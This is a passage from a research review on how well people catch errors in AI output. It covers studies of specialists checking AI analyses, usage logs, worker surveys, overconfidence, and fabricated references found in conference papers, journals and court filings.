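Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came between the two. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the evidence is weak.

### How specialists use what they know

Many professionals can't test their results the way a programmer tests code by running it. For *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Each used an AI agent called Claude Science on their own data for about an hour. All ten checked its work by looking at images of the tissue, and none would have trusted a result after seeing only the agent's explanation and code.

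They also drew on facts that the images didn't contain. One scientist agreed with the agent's warning about part of the data because they remembered that an antibody had run out during the experiment. Another, who gave themselves the lowest rating for comfort with coding, knew which other markers to examine before accepting the agent's cell outlines. A skilled programmer from outside the field couldn't easily have made either judgment.

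The same kind of knowledge can also lead people to explain away an error. In one case, the agent chose an unsuitable method for outlining cells in a tissue, then flagged some of the cells as unusually large. One scientist decided that they were "just big cells" and that this depended on the tissue. Someone who knew less biology might have had no explanation ready, but might also not have known that the cells were suspicious.

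Checking was sometimes slow. This scientist needed 24 minutes to get from the first failed attempt to a working view of the images in their usual software. The study describes how specialists check AI work, but Hugie and colleagues didn't assess whether the scientists' conclusions were correct, and they observed no novices. It therefore can't show how accurate the specialists' checking was or how it compares with that of novices.

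In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people new to data visualization used ChatGPT to make charts, which had an average of 2.4 design flaws. The researchers found only three attempts to verify the data, and participants rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people took a test with help from an AI assistant. Novices used it mainly to learn about questions they were unsure of, often by pasting in the exam question. Experts used it mainly to confirm their own answers, and they more often recognized and ignored its false claims.

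### What usage logs can add

Laboratory participants know that someone is watching. Logs of ordinary use avoid this problem and cover far more people, but researchers usually can't tell from the logs whether the AI's output was right.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its Claude chatbot during one week in January. A model classified which of 11 behaviors, such as checking facts, the user showed in each conversation. In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, code or an app. In these conversations, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1).

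These differences fit the idea that people question work less when it looks finished. But Anthropic didn't compare polished and rough versions of the same work, and it offers other explanations. Accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, such as the design of an app's screen. People may also run the code or show the document to a colleague, which wouldn't appear in the conversation. Such a log would also have missed most of the biologists' looking at images.

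The index doesn't separate experts from novices, but Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) does, using about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task from the transcript. In sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%, after adjusting for the kind and value of the work. Novices also gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A user's occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%.

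The measure of expertise has a mild form of the leakage problem in the notebooks. Claude rated users' expertise partly by what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it. People who corrected Claude well were therefore more likely both to be rated as experts and to succeed, so the analysis can't show that subject knowledge caused their success.

Experience with the tool seems to change supervision in a different way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports another Anthropic analysis, in which new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when to step in, or they may have been giving it harder work.

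Logs are least useful for finding errors that nobody notices. A session could count as a verified success if the code passed its tests or the user said they were satisfied. Many programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment could have met that standard with a silent defect still in their code.

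## Surveys on confidence in AI and critical thinking

Surveys can cover many occupations at once and, unlike usage logs, can record why someone skipped a check, but they rely on people to remember and describe their own work accurately. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. People reported thinking critically about a task less often the more confident they were in the AI, and more often the more confident they were in their own ability. Six of the seven researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells AI assistants.

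### 936 examples from work

Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 72% of them were under 35. Each described three times they had used AI at work. After removing vague and duplicate answers, the researchers were left with 936 examples. In one, a nurse used ChatGPT to write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics, and in another, a teacher generated a picture about hand washing.

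For each example, participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had done any critical thinking. The researchers had first shown them what might count, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code. Participants answered yes for 555 examples, or 59%. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in their ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate its output.

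Lee and colleagues analyzed the answers with logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes while holding the others constant. The coefficient for confidence in the AI was −0.69, so each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds by e^−0.69, which roughly halved them. The 555 yes answers and 381 no answers give odds of about 1.46. Starting from those odds, one extra point of confidence would lower them to about 0.73, or a 42% chance of a yes.

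| One step up in | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a yes, starting from 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI | −0.69 | 0.50 | 42% |
| Confidence in doing the task alone | 0.26 | 1.30 | 65% |
| Confidence in evaluating the output | 0.31 | 1.36 | 67% |
| General tendency to reflect on work | 0.52 | 1.68 | 71% |

(A step is one point on the five-point scale for confidence, and one standard deviation for the tendency to reflect.)

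Offsetting one extra point of confidence in the AI would take between two and three extra points of self-confidence. The evidence for the two kinds of self-confidence is also weaker, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.046 after correction for multiple tests. General trust in AI had no detectable effect once the analysis included confidence in the AI for the particular task.

Participants also compared the effort of six mental activities with and without AI.

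| Activity | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organizing and summarizing | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Lee and colleagues conclude from participants' written comments that effort shifts from producing work to verifying it, fitting it to the task and supervising the AI. For example, 111 people wrote that AI made it easier to find information, and 56 wrote that its answers could be wrong and needed verifying. One lawyer said ChatGPT tends to invent material that supports whatever point the user is making, so checking takes up valuable time.

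The ratings only partly support this conclusion. People reported extra effort most often for evaluation, but more than half said evaluation took less effort with AI. Checking can take up a larger share of the work without taking more time. If AI cuts an hour of writing to 15 minutes and 20 minutes of checking to 15, checking goes from a quarter of the job to half of it.

### Why people didn't check

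Lee and colleagues sorted the reasons for not thinking critically into awareness, motivation and ability.

In the awareness category, the largest group was 83 people who trusted or relied on the AI. Another 55 considered their task trivial, such as writing a social media post, and 14 needed the output only for a secondary purpose. One participant was so sure ChatGPT could make a passage sound professional that they never thought to check.

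Among the reasons related to motivation, 44 people said they lacked time, including a sales representative who risked losing the job if they missed a daily quota. Another 11 didn't see checking as their responsibility. A marketing writer left it to others on the team, which is sensible if they do check.

Ability was a barrier for some respondents. Fifty-eight found it hard to inspect the AI's output, often because they didn't know the subject, and 72 found it hard to improve the output, even when they could see it was lacking. One of the 72 received negative comments from colleagues on a document ChatGPT had helped write, and still didn't know how to make it better.

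Subject knowledge would mainly help people with this third kind of problem. An expert with a daily quota is still short of time, and may be more likely than a novice to see a task as trivial. The counts can't show which obstacle is most common because they include only people who happened to mention each one.

### What the survey can't show

Lee and colleagues didn't test anyone's skill or check whether the AI's output contained errors. Their definition of critical thinking also included writing a better prompt and toning down pompous phrases. A person could therefore truthfully report thinking critically after missing every error in a document, while someone who glanced at a correct document could report that they hadn't, even though they missed nothing.

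The researchers acknowledge that self-confidence is not the same as expertise. In the think-aloud study, people who were more comfortable delegating to AI were more confident in their notebooks, but their notebooks were no better.

People may also think less hard because the AI is reliable. Suppose a chatbot gets 99 of 100 grammar corrections right but 80 of 100 legal summaries. A worker who checks 30% of the corrections and 90% of the summaries will leave an average of 0.7 errors unchecked in the corrections and two in the summaries. A survey would record less critical thinking on the grammar task, where fewer errors get through. Researchers would have to know how often the AI was right in each of the 936 examples to tell justified confidence from overreliance.

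Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that more frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. Gerlich attributed this to people handing their thinking over to the tools. The main criticism is that a correlation measured at one time can't show which came first. People who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more.

People's reports about their own AI use may also be unreliable. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would prefer to use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate of use was 47%. On the easy versions, such as adding 27 and 56, the figures were 20% and 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they managed their chatbot use during a science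 task nor how well they did on the task.

### Confidence compared with test scores

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) compared people's estimates of their performance with their actual scores. In the study, 246 US adults answered 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT beside each one. They had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem, and they rated their confidence in each answer.

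Participants solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. People in an earlier study had averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI, while ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. So participants probably did much better than they would have alone, but slightly worse than if they had copied every answer.

Much of the overconfidence seems to have been about ChatGPT. Participants thought it would have solved almost 18 problems by itself, overrating it about as much as they overrated themselves. (A few people must have entered impossible numbers above 20, which pushed up this average.) Their estimate before they started was about 16.5, so working with a fallible assistant for an hour or less seems to have raised their opinion of it. They hadn't learned which answers were wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who argued with a misleading chatbot also failed to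 become warier without feedback.

Participants' confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it was wrong. On a scale of 0 to 100, confidence averaged 82 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. If confidence in correct and incorrect answers followed normal distributions with equal variance, this would correspond to a d' of about 0.4. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Someone who rechecked only the answers they felt unsure about would have missed many errors.

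People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more. The correlation was 0.21, which means they overestimated by about 0.8 of a problem more for each standard deviation of self-rated understanding. Fernandes and colleagues call the correlations small and advise caution. Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, makes a stronger claim, quoting one of the researchers as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But participants rated their own AI literacy, and someone who tends to overrate themselves would probably overrate both their literacy and their score, even if knowing about AI had no effect on their judgment.

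The researchers also report that the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overrate themselves most, disappeared when people used AI. In the raw figures, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated their scores by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Some of that gap is expected by chance, because bad luck on a test lowers a person's score but not their estimate. After accounting for this noise with a statistical model, the researchers found no remaining effect. This doesn't show that experts and novices judge AI output in their field equally well, because scores reflect less of people's own skill when most of them get most of their answers from the same chatbot.

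According to Aalto University, the project included a second experiment, which brought the total to about 500 participants, and promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Most participants rarely sent more than one message per problem, and often pasted in the question and accepted the answer.

### How often workers say they check

Figures from surveys of workers in general vary widely, partly because the surveys ask different questions. In *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, based on their global research with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. That figure includes people who check nine outputs in ten. *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job* (Desmarais, 2025), a Euronews article on what seems to be the same survey, says that most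 employees admit they don't fact-check AI results, which makes occasional lapses sound habitual.

In the US survey by Kelley and colleagues, most people said they check AI output at least sometimes. This is consistent with the 66%, because most people could check sometimes and still skip it at other times.

Resume Now, a company that sells an AI resume builder, published two surveys in 2026, each of more than 1,000 employed US adults. In April, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it, according to Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026). *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that in August, 97% said they rely on human judgment before turning to AI. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the August question was about whom people consult first, and someone can ask a colleague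 before asking a chatbot and still use the chatbot's answer without reviewing it.

People's views on what should happen are a poor guide to what they do. HCAMag's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* describes a 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at work. In the survey, 17% thought AI could run with minimal human involvement, while 70% wanted light review or dedicated oversight. Connext Global, which ran the survey, supplies outsourced staff and could benefit if companies hire people to oversee AI.

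None of these surveys shows whether respondents' confidence is justified. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, reports a survey by WalkMe, which sells software that guides employees through other software. The survey found that workers have largely stopped faking AI expertise. WalkMe's chief executive suggests that they now have unearned confidence, but checking this would require testing their skill.

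In *Do Employees Double-Check AI?*, Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana (2026) propose an experiment that would record checking in system logs. Participants would do a literature review with AI output that includes fabricated citations and misleading conclusions, under different levels of time pressure and ability to verify. Unlike general surveys, this could show who checks under the same conditions.

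### Workslop and the people who receive it

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks professional but has too little substance to be useful. Researchers at Stanford and the workplace coaching company BetterUp found that about 40% of US workers had encountered it. Scott's *The Workslop Crisis*, an article from the business software company Workday, reports that each case took a colleague around two hours to rework, and puts the cost at about $9 million for a company of 10,000 people. That is $2,250 for each of the 4,000 people affected, or about 22 two-hour cases at $50 an hour. The total therefore depends heavily on how accurately people remember the number of cases and the time they took.

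Recipients also had to judge that a colleague had used AI and that the result was poor. They could mistake a dull report written by a person for workslop, and might overlook a well-argued report with a wrong growth rate. These surveys can count only the bad work that someone noticed, so reported workslop could fall if reviewers became worse at catching errors.

*How AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload*, a survey by the business website Founder Reports, seems to bear more directly on expertise. Managers and senior leaders were more likely than employees who don't manage others to have to redo work that relied too heavily on AI. But managers also review more work, which could entirely explain the difference. If one document in ten needs redoing and everyone is equally good at noticing, a person who reads ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one, compared with 41% for a person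 who reads five.

*AI Debt*, a 2026 preprint, emphasizes that the person who saves time with AI is often not the one who has to check its output. An employee may save an hour on a report that a manager then spends two hours checking. The consulting experiment measured how much sooner participants finished, but not any time a colleague would have spent finding and fixing the mistakes.

### The burden of checking

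Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, describes this burden in an opinion article, *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026). She argues that people usually know when their own writing is good enough, but when they check someone else's text, they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or when to stop looking. Finding an error leads to more work because the correction also needs checking, and an hour of checking that finds nothing can feel wasted.

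Feigh cites research suggesting that some of this affects detection as well as morale. A meta-analysis of 86 studies found that people remember material they produced far better than what they only read, so someone who wrote a draft may more easily notice a later contradiction than someone who got it from a chatbot. Another study found that people are less likely to fix a mistake they have found when fixing it takes more work. In a third, AI reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

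The evidence on total time is mixed. Feigh mentions real productivity gains in office work, but also a randomized trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI while believing they had been faster. That trial compared work with and without AI, so it doesn't isolate the time spent checking. It also used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't describe current models. Feigh concludes that the research doesn't establish a universal verification "tax".

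Press coverage has been less careful. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) presents Feigh's article as a set of findings, under the headline claim that errors are erasing any productivity gains. *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* (Gaetano, 2026), from the accounting trade press, makes a milder claim.

The burden might also change who checks the work. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that expert reviewers may resign under the strain, and that companies may replace them with junior colleagues who trust AI more and approve its work faster. Companies would then have more trouble training the next generation of experts. This is an argument about what could happen, but the junior radiology residents who saw misleading risk estimates were much easier to mislead than the senior ones. A company that measured only how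 quickly reviewers approved documents would see the replacement as an improvement.

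## Fabricated references and AI errors that passed expert review

Expert reviewers read most scientific papers before publication, and anyone can inspect the papers afterward, so they are a good place to look for AI errors that experts missed in real work rather than in experiments with planted mistakes. Most of the research covers fabricated references, which cite works that don't exist or give invented details for works that do. Checking whether a paper exists usually takes a search rather than scientific judgment, so researchers can check references by the million.

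### Accepted papers at machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report scanning 4,841 of them and confirming 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had read each paper. The researchers work for GPTZero, which sells the software they used.

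The software flagged references it couldn't find online, and a person then checked each one. The team counted invented or blended titles, authors and publication details, but not misspellings, dead links or other slips a person could plausibly make.

*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the NeurIPS board as saying that it had instructed reviewers that year to flag hallucinations. The board also argued that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, because an author might have given a chatbot a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the citation. Something like this seems to have happened with at least one of the 53 papers, whose authors told GPTZero that a mistake had occurred in generating a reference and supplied the real paper they had meant, which had the same first author. People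 can know a source well and still publish a false description of it if they don't read what the AI wrote.

GPTZero had earlier checked 300 of about 20,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that 50 of the 300 (17%) had at least one fabricated reference, and that most of the three to five reviewers per paper missed it. Two of the papers listed had an average rating of 8 out of 10, but only four averaged 6 or more, so reviewers had doubts about most of them, whether or not they noticed the references. The 17% can't be compared with the 1.1% at NeurIPS, because it covers submissions before selection and GPTZero doesn't present the 300 as a random sample.

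ICLR's organizers then ran their own automated check, which produced many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The organizers rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication but allowed appeals (ICLR, 2026).

At ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, reviewers identified many nonexistent references themselves, and the organizers rejected those submissions. A later check of the final versions of accepted papers found more than 100 others. Software flagged the references, senior organizers confirmed that the works didn't exist, and ACL then rejected the papers.

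### How common fabricated references are

Estimates of how many papers contain fabricated references vary widely, even for the same conference. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports at least two likely fabricated references in about one in 20 NeurIPS 2025 papers. GPTZero's published list includes about one in 90 papers, each with at least one fabricated reference. Part of the difference may be that GPTZero said it had found hundreds of cases but listed only 100 confirmed ones. Russinovich and colleagues counted nonexistent works and badly wrong author lists, and ignored differences in year or venue. Some of the papers with fabricated references had won awards.

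An audit can also greatly overcount fabricated references. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter repeated the audit and corrected the result. The new version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reports 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The original software had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made real identifiers look invented.

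The corrected audit also shows how hard automatic detection is. Its first pass flagged 49 references as possible fabrications but caught only five of the 13 actual ones, a hit rate of 38%. It wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of real references, but these were so much more common that nine out of ten flags were wrong.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, likewise found that most suspicious references were ordinary errors or valid variants. It confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026.

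The rise in fabricated references is clearer than how common they are. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with a fabricated reference. The share of papers with one rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

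Fabricated references have also become more common in medical journals. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*, looking for references whose titles matched no existing publication. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

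Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method on 111 million references. The references came from papers on three preprint sites, where researchers post work that journals may not have reviewed yet, and in PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. Some references match no database because of typing errors, obscure sources or faulty text extraction, so the researchers measured how often this happened before chatbots and attributed only the later increase to AI. For example, if 1.2% of references had no match before chatbots and 1.6% have none now, they would estimate that AI invented 0.4%.

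The method accounts for the fact that bad citations existed before chatbots, but it assumes that ordinary mistakes stayed about as common as before. It also can't show which references AI invented. By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on the preprint site arXiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central were invented. Across all four collections, the researchers projected about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

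They estimated 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice the 4,046 that Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years. The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a PubMed number, which left out 23% of them. Invented papers have no PubMed number, so many fabrications were probably among the unchecked references. Practical Neurology also notes that Topaz and colleagues tested how many of their flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabrications they had missed.

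### How many do reviewers catch?

The conference audits can't settle this because accepted papers, like the law students' finished assignments, contain only the errors that nobody removed. NeurIPS reviewers might have stopped 500 papers besides the 53 that got through, or they might have stopped none. ACL's statement shows that its reviewers caught some fabrications and missed others, but doesn't give the number they caught.

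Zhao and colleagues came closest to measuring a detection rate. They compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with the versions that journals later published, which still contained about 85% of the invented references.

Reviewers therefore removed at most about 15% of the invented references in these papers, and probably fewer, since authors and copy editors may have removed some. But the comparison includes only published papers, so it leaves out any case where a reviewer noticed an invented reference and the journal rejected the paper because of it.

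The researchers also had data on 30,981 papers that arXiv's moderators had rejected. These papers had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted ones, yet an estimated 79% of all invented references still got through moderation. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they were probably rejecting papers that had other problems too. A careful researcher's paper with one invented citation wouldn't have those problems to alert them. Most of the affected papers were like this, with a small share of invented references among many real ones.

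Invented references were only somewhat less common in more prestigious journals. The top tenth of PubMed Central journals by impact had fewer and the bottom tenth had more, but there was no consistent pattern among the journals in between.

### Why expert reviewers miss them

Reviewers mainly judge whether a paper's argument holds and whether its results are new. They can do both without opening most of the references. The arXiv papers in Zhao and colleagues' audit had about 30 references each, so spending two minutes on each reference would add an hour to a review. Reviewers would spend almost all of that hour confirming that real papers exist, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

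*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified the 100 NeurIPS references that GPTZero had flagged. In 66 of them every detail was false, and 27 mixed real and false details. About a third included a working link or identifier that led to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked it and saw a real article might not have checked further.

Knowing the field could make some of these references more convincing. One credits the economist Claudia Goldin with an article on occupational choices and the gender wage gap. She didn't write that article, but she is famous for her work on women's pay, so the reference could seem familiar to a reader who knows of her in a way it wouldn't to someone who had never heard of her.

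This explanation is plausible, but Ansari inferred it from the references without observing or interviewing any reviewers. Ansari also stresses that all 100 references combined several kinds of deception, but the coding method made this almost inevitable because it gave every reference a main and a secondary category.

Two references listed an author called "Firstname Lastname". Anyone who read those lines would have noticed the mistake, with or without knowledge of machine learning. The reviewers therefore probably never read them, and presumably neither did the authors.

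*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about attention. Ten experts in the study seldom mentioned specific kinds of hallucination in AI answers until they had a checklist. They were scientists and engineers recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, all with at least ten years of research experience. Each chose three papers they had written, asked an AI system 12 questions about them, and commented on the answers while reading.

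All ten compared the AI's answers with the papers themselves and pointed out places where the answers misrepresented a paper. Only one set out to check the citations. On a second reading, with the checklist of 34 questions, either five or eight of them (the paper's text and table disagree) found invented citation details.

The checklist didn't teach these scientists anything about their own papers, so lack of subject knowledge can't explain what they missed the first time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know AI invents citations, or found checking them too tedious in a two-hour session. Some of the improvement could have come from reading the answers twice. The system used an older, fairly small model, which probably made more obvious mistakes than current models do. The study had no novices.

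### Do experienced authors make fewer of these errors?

Authors have the first chance to catch a fabricated reference. Zhao and colleagues counted the pre-2023 publications of each affected paper's last author, who in many fields is the senior researcher. They compared these counts with those for papers from the same field and time.

| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Last author's earlier publications, compared with similar papers |
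|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 62% fewer |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 63% fewer |
| SSRN (mostly social science preprints) | 1.91% | 73% fewer |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% | 27% fewer |

Less experienced researchers know fewer of the papers in their field, so they may find it harder to spot an invented one. But they may also ask AI for references more often. If a new researcher takes 20 references from a chatbot and a senior one takes two, the new researcher will publish more invented references even if both check equally well. Researchers whose papers contained invented references also increased their output faster than others, which is consistent with heavier use of AI.

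Small teams had higher rates of invented references than large ones. Large teams may have more people checking the reference list, or they may use AI differently. A fair comparison would need the number of invented references the AI gave each author, which nobody recorded.

Senior people make these errors too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that editors of a higher education journal coauthored an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references didn't exist or had wrong details. Some of the references credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written.

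### Invented cases in court

Legal filings face a different kind of scrutiny from academic papers because an opposing lawyer can use a false reference to discredit the other side, while a peer reviewer gains little by finding one.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which had 1,398 cases worldwide in early May 2026. It includes cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few where reliance was only alleged. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives the US figures as of July 27, 2026.

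| Who submitted or wrote the material | 2025 | 2026, to July 27 |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Judges | 4 | 4 |
| Expert witnesses | 4 | 2 |

Lawyers accounted for almost 40% of the US cases in both years. In Canada, people representing themselves accounted for 78% of the 111 decisions that Law360 Canada describes.

These shares don't show whether lawyers catch invented cases better than other people do, because nobody knows how many cases the AI invented for each group. Judges may also be more likely to check a filing that looks amateurish. As Law360 Canada points out, a false citation that the court, the opponent and the author all miss is never counted.

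Most of the known cases among lawyers come from small practices. Stanford CIS examined 114 cases and found that half of the firms were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. These lawyers may have fewer colleagues to check their work. However, small firms are common, so their lawyers would make up much of any list.

The mistakes sometimes get past the person who decides the case. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in a case that involved two invented precedents and two real ones that had been misrepresented. The database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI in that case.

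A misrepresented source is harder to catch than an invented one, because a search will show that it exists. Misrepresentation is also common. Of the 50 most recent decisions in Charlotin's database in early May 2026, 21 involved a false quotation or a misdescribed source, usually alongside an invented source. To notice a misdescription, someone has to open the source and understand it well enough to see that it doesn't support the claim. Subject knowledge should help more with this than with checking whether a case exists.

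Zhao and colleagues believe that in science, too, false descriptions of real sources are more common than invented titles, but they couldn't measure the false descriptions. Their audit also didn't cover wrong figures or faulty proofs, which someone would have to recalculate or work through. The published rates of fabricated references are therefore little help in estimating how many other AI errors get past reviewers.

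### The Deloitte report

Consulting reports usually have fewer outside readers than court filings. In 2025 Deloitte refunded the Australian government about A$98,000 for a report with fabricated citations. GPTZero later checked the report's 141 citations and found problems with more than 30, including 19 that it classified as hallucinations.

Press reports at the time credited the discovery to Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law. One of the first things he noticed was a book attributed to a law professor at his university. Its title seemed outside her field, and the book did not exist.

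Here, knowing the people in the field made a false reference look odd. The Goldin reference is harder to recognize as false because its title fits her work. Rudge's discovery shows that a specialist can catch an invented source without checking the whole list, but one case can't show how often this happens. Other specialists may have read the same page without noticing the error, and nobody would have reported that.

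### New rules and automated checks

Conferences now hold authors responsible for whatever the AI writes. ICLR (2025) requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and rejects papers with extensive undisclosed use. Courts are adding similar duties. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires people to verify that the authorities in their filings exist and are accurately cited.

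Such rules give people a reason to check, but they don't make checking faster. Software can at least speed up checking whether a source exists. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each. At that price, NeurIPS could have checked all 21,575 of its 2025 submissions for less than $900. A person would still have to review what the software flagged, as ICLR's organizers did, because an author could otherwise have a paper rejected over a translated title.

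Topaz and colleagues want journals to build automatic reference checks into their submission systems and to screen papers they have already published. Checks at submission would leave reviewers more time for errors that require subject knowledge to detect, but could also lead reviewers to assume that the software has caught every fabricated reference.

Nine of İlter's 13 fabricated references combined parts of real publications, and an automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of those nine. İlter had to read the entries to find the rest.

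Search engines may also become less useful for checking references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that exist only as references in other papers. Their audit accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so it would have missed a fabricated reference that several papers had copied.

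## Does teaching people how AI fails help them catch its errors?

Software can check whether a cited paper exists, but companies rely on readers to catch most other errors, so they have a reason to train those readers. Trials of training, warnings and on-screen prompts suggest that making people suspicious of AI is easier than making them better at judging it. Suspicion helps most when people can recognize an error as soon as they look, but otherwise it can lead them to reject correct answers as well.

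### How distrust can look like learning

Misinformation researchers have argued about this problem for several years. "Inoculation" games teach players to recognize the tricks that fake news relies on. Early studies of two such games, Bad News and Go Viral!, seemed to show that they worked. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed five of these studies in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*. When the true and fake headlines were comparable, playing the games made people more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from fake ones.

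Testing people on true headlines as well as fake ones doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose players flag 21% of fake headlines and 5% of true ones before a game, and 58% and 26% afterward. The gap doubles from 16 points to 32, even though d', a measure of how well people tell fake headlines from true ones, stays at about 0.84. When people flag very few headlines, the gap has to be small, so it can grow just because they flag more of everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham avoided this by comparing ROC curves instead.

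Later findings on the games have been more favorable. Leder and colleagues (2024) found that adding a feedback exercise to Bad News improved discernment. Simchon and colleagues (2025) combined 33 inoculation experiments in a signal detection analysis and concluded that inoculation improves discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Whichever side is right, a trial of AI training needs to include correct output as well as errors.

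### General lessons about AI

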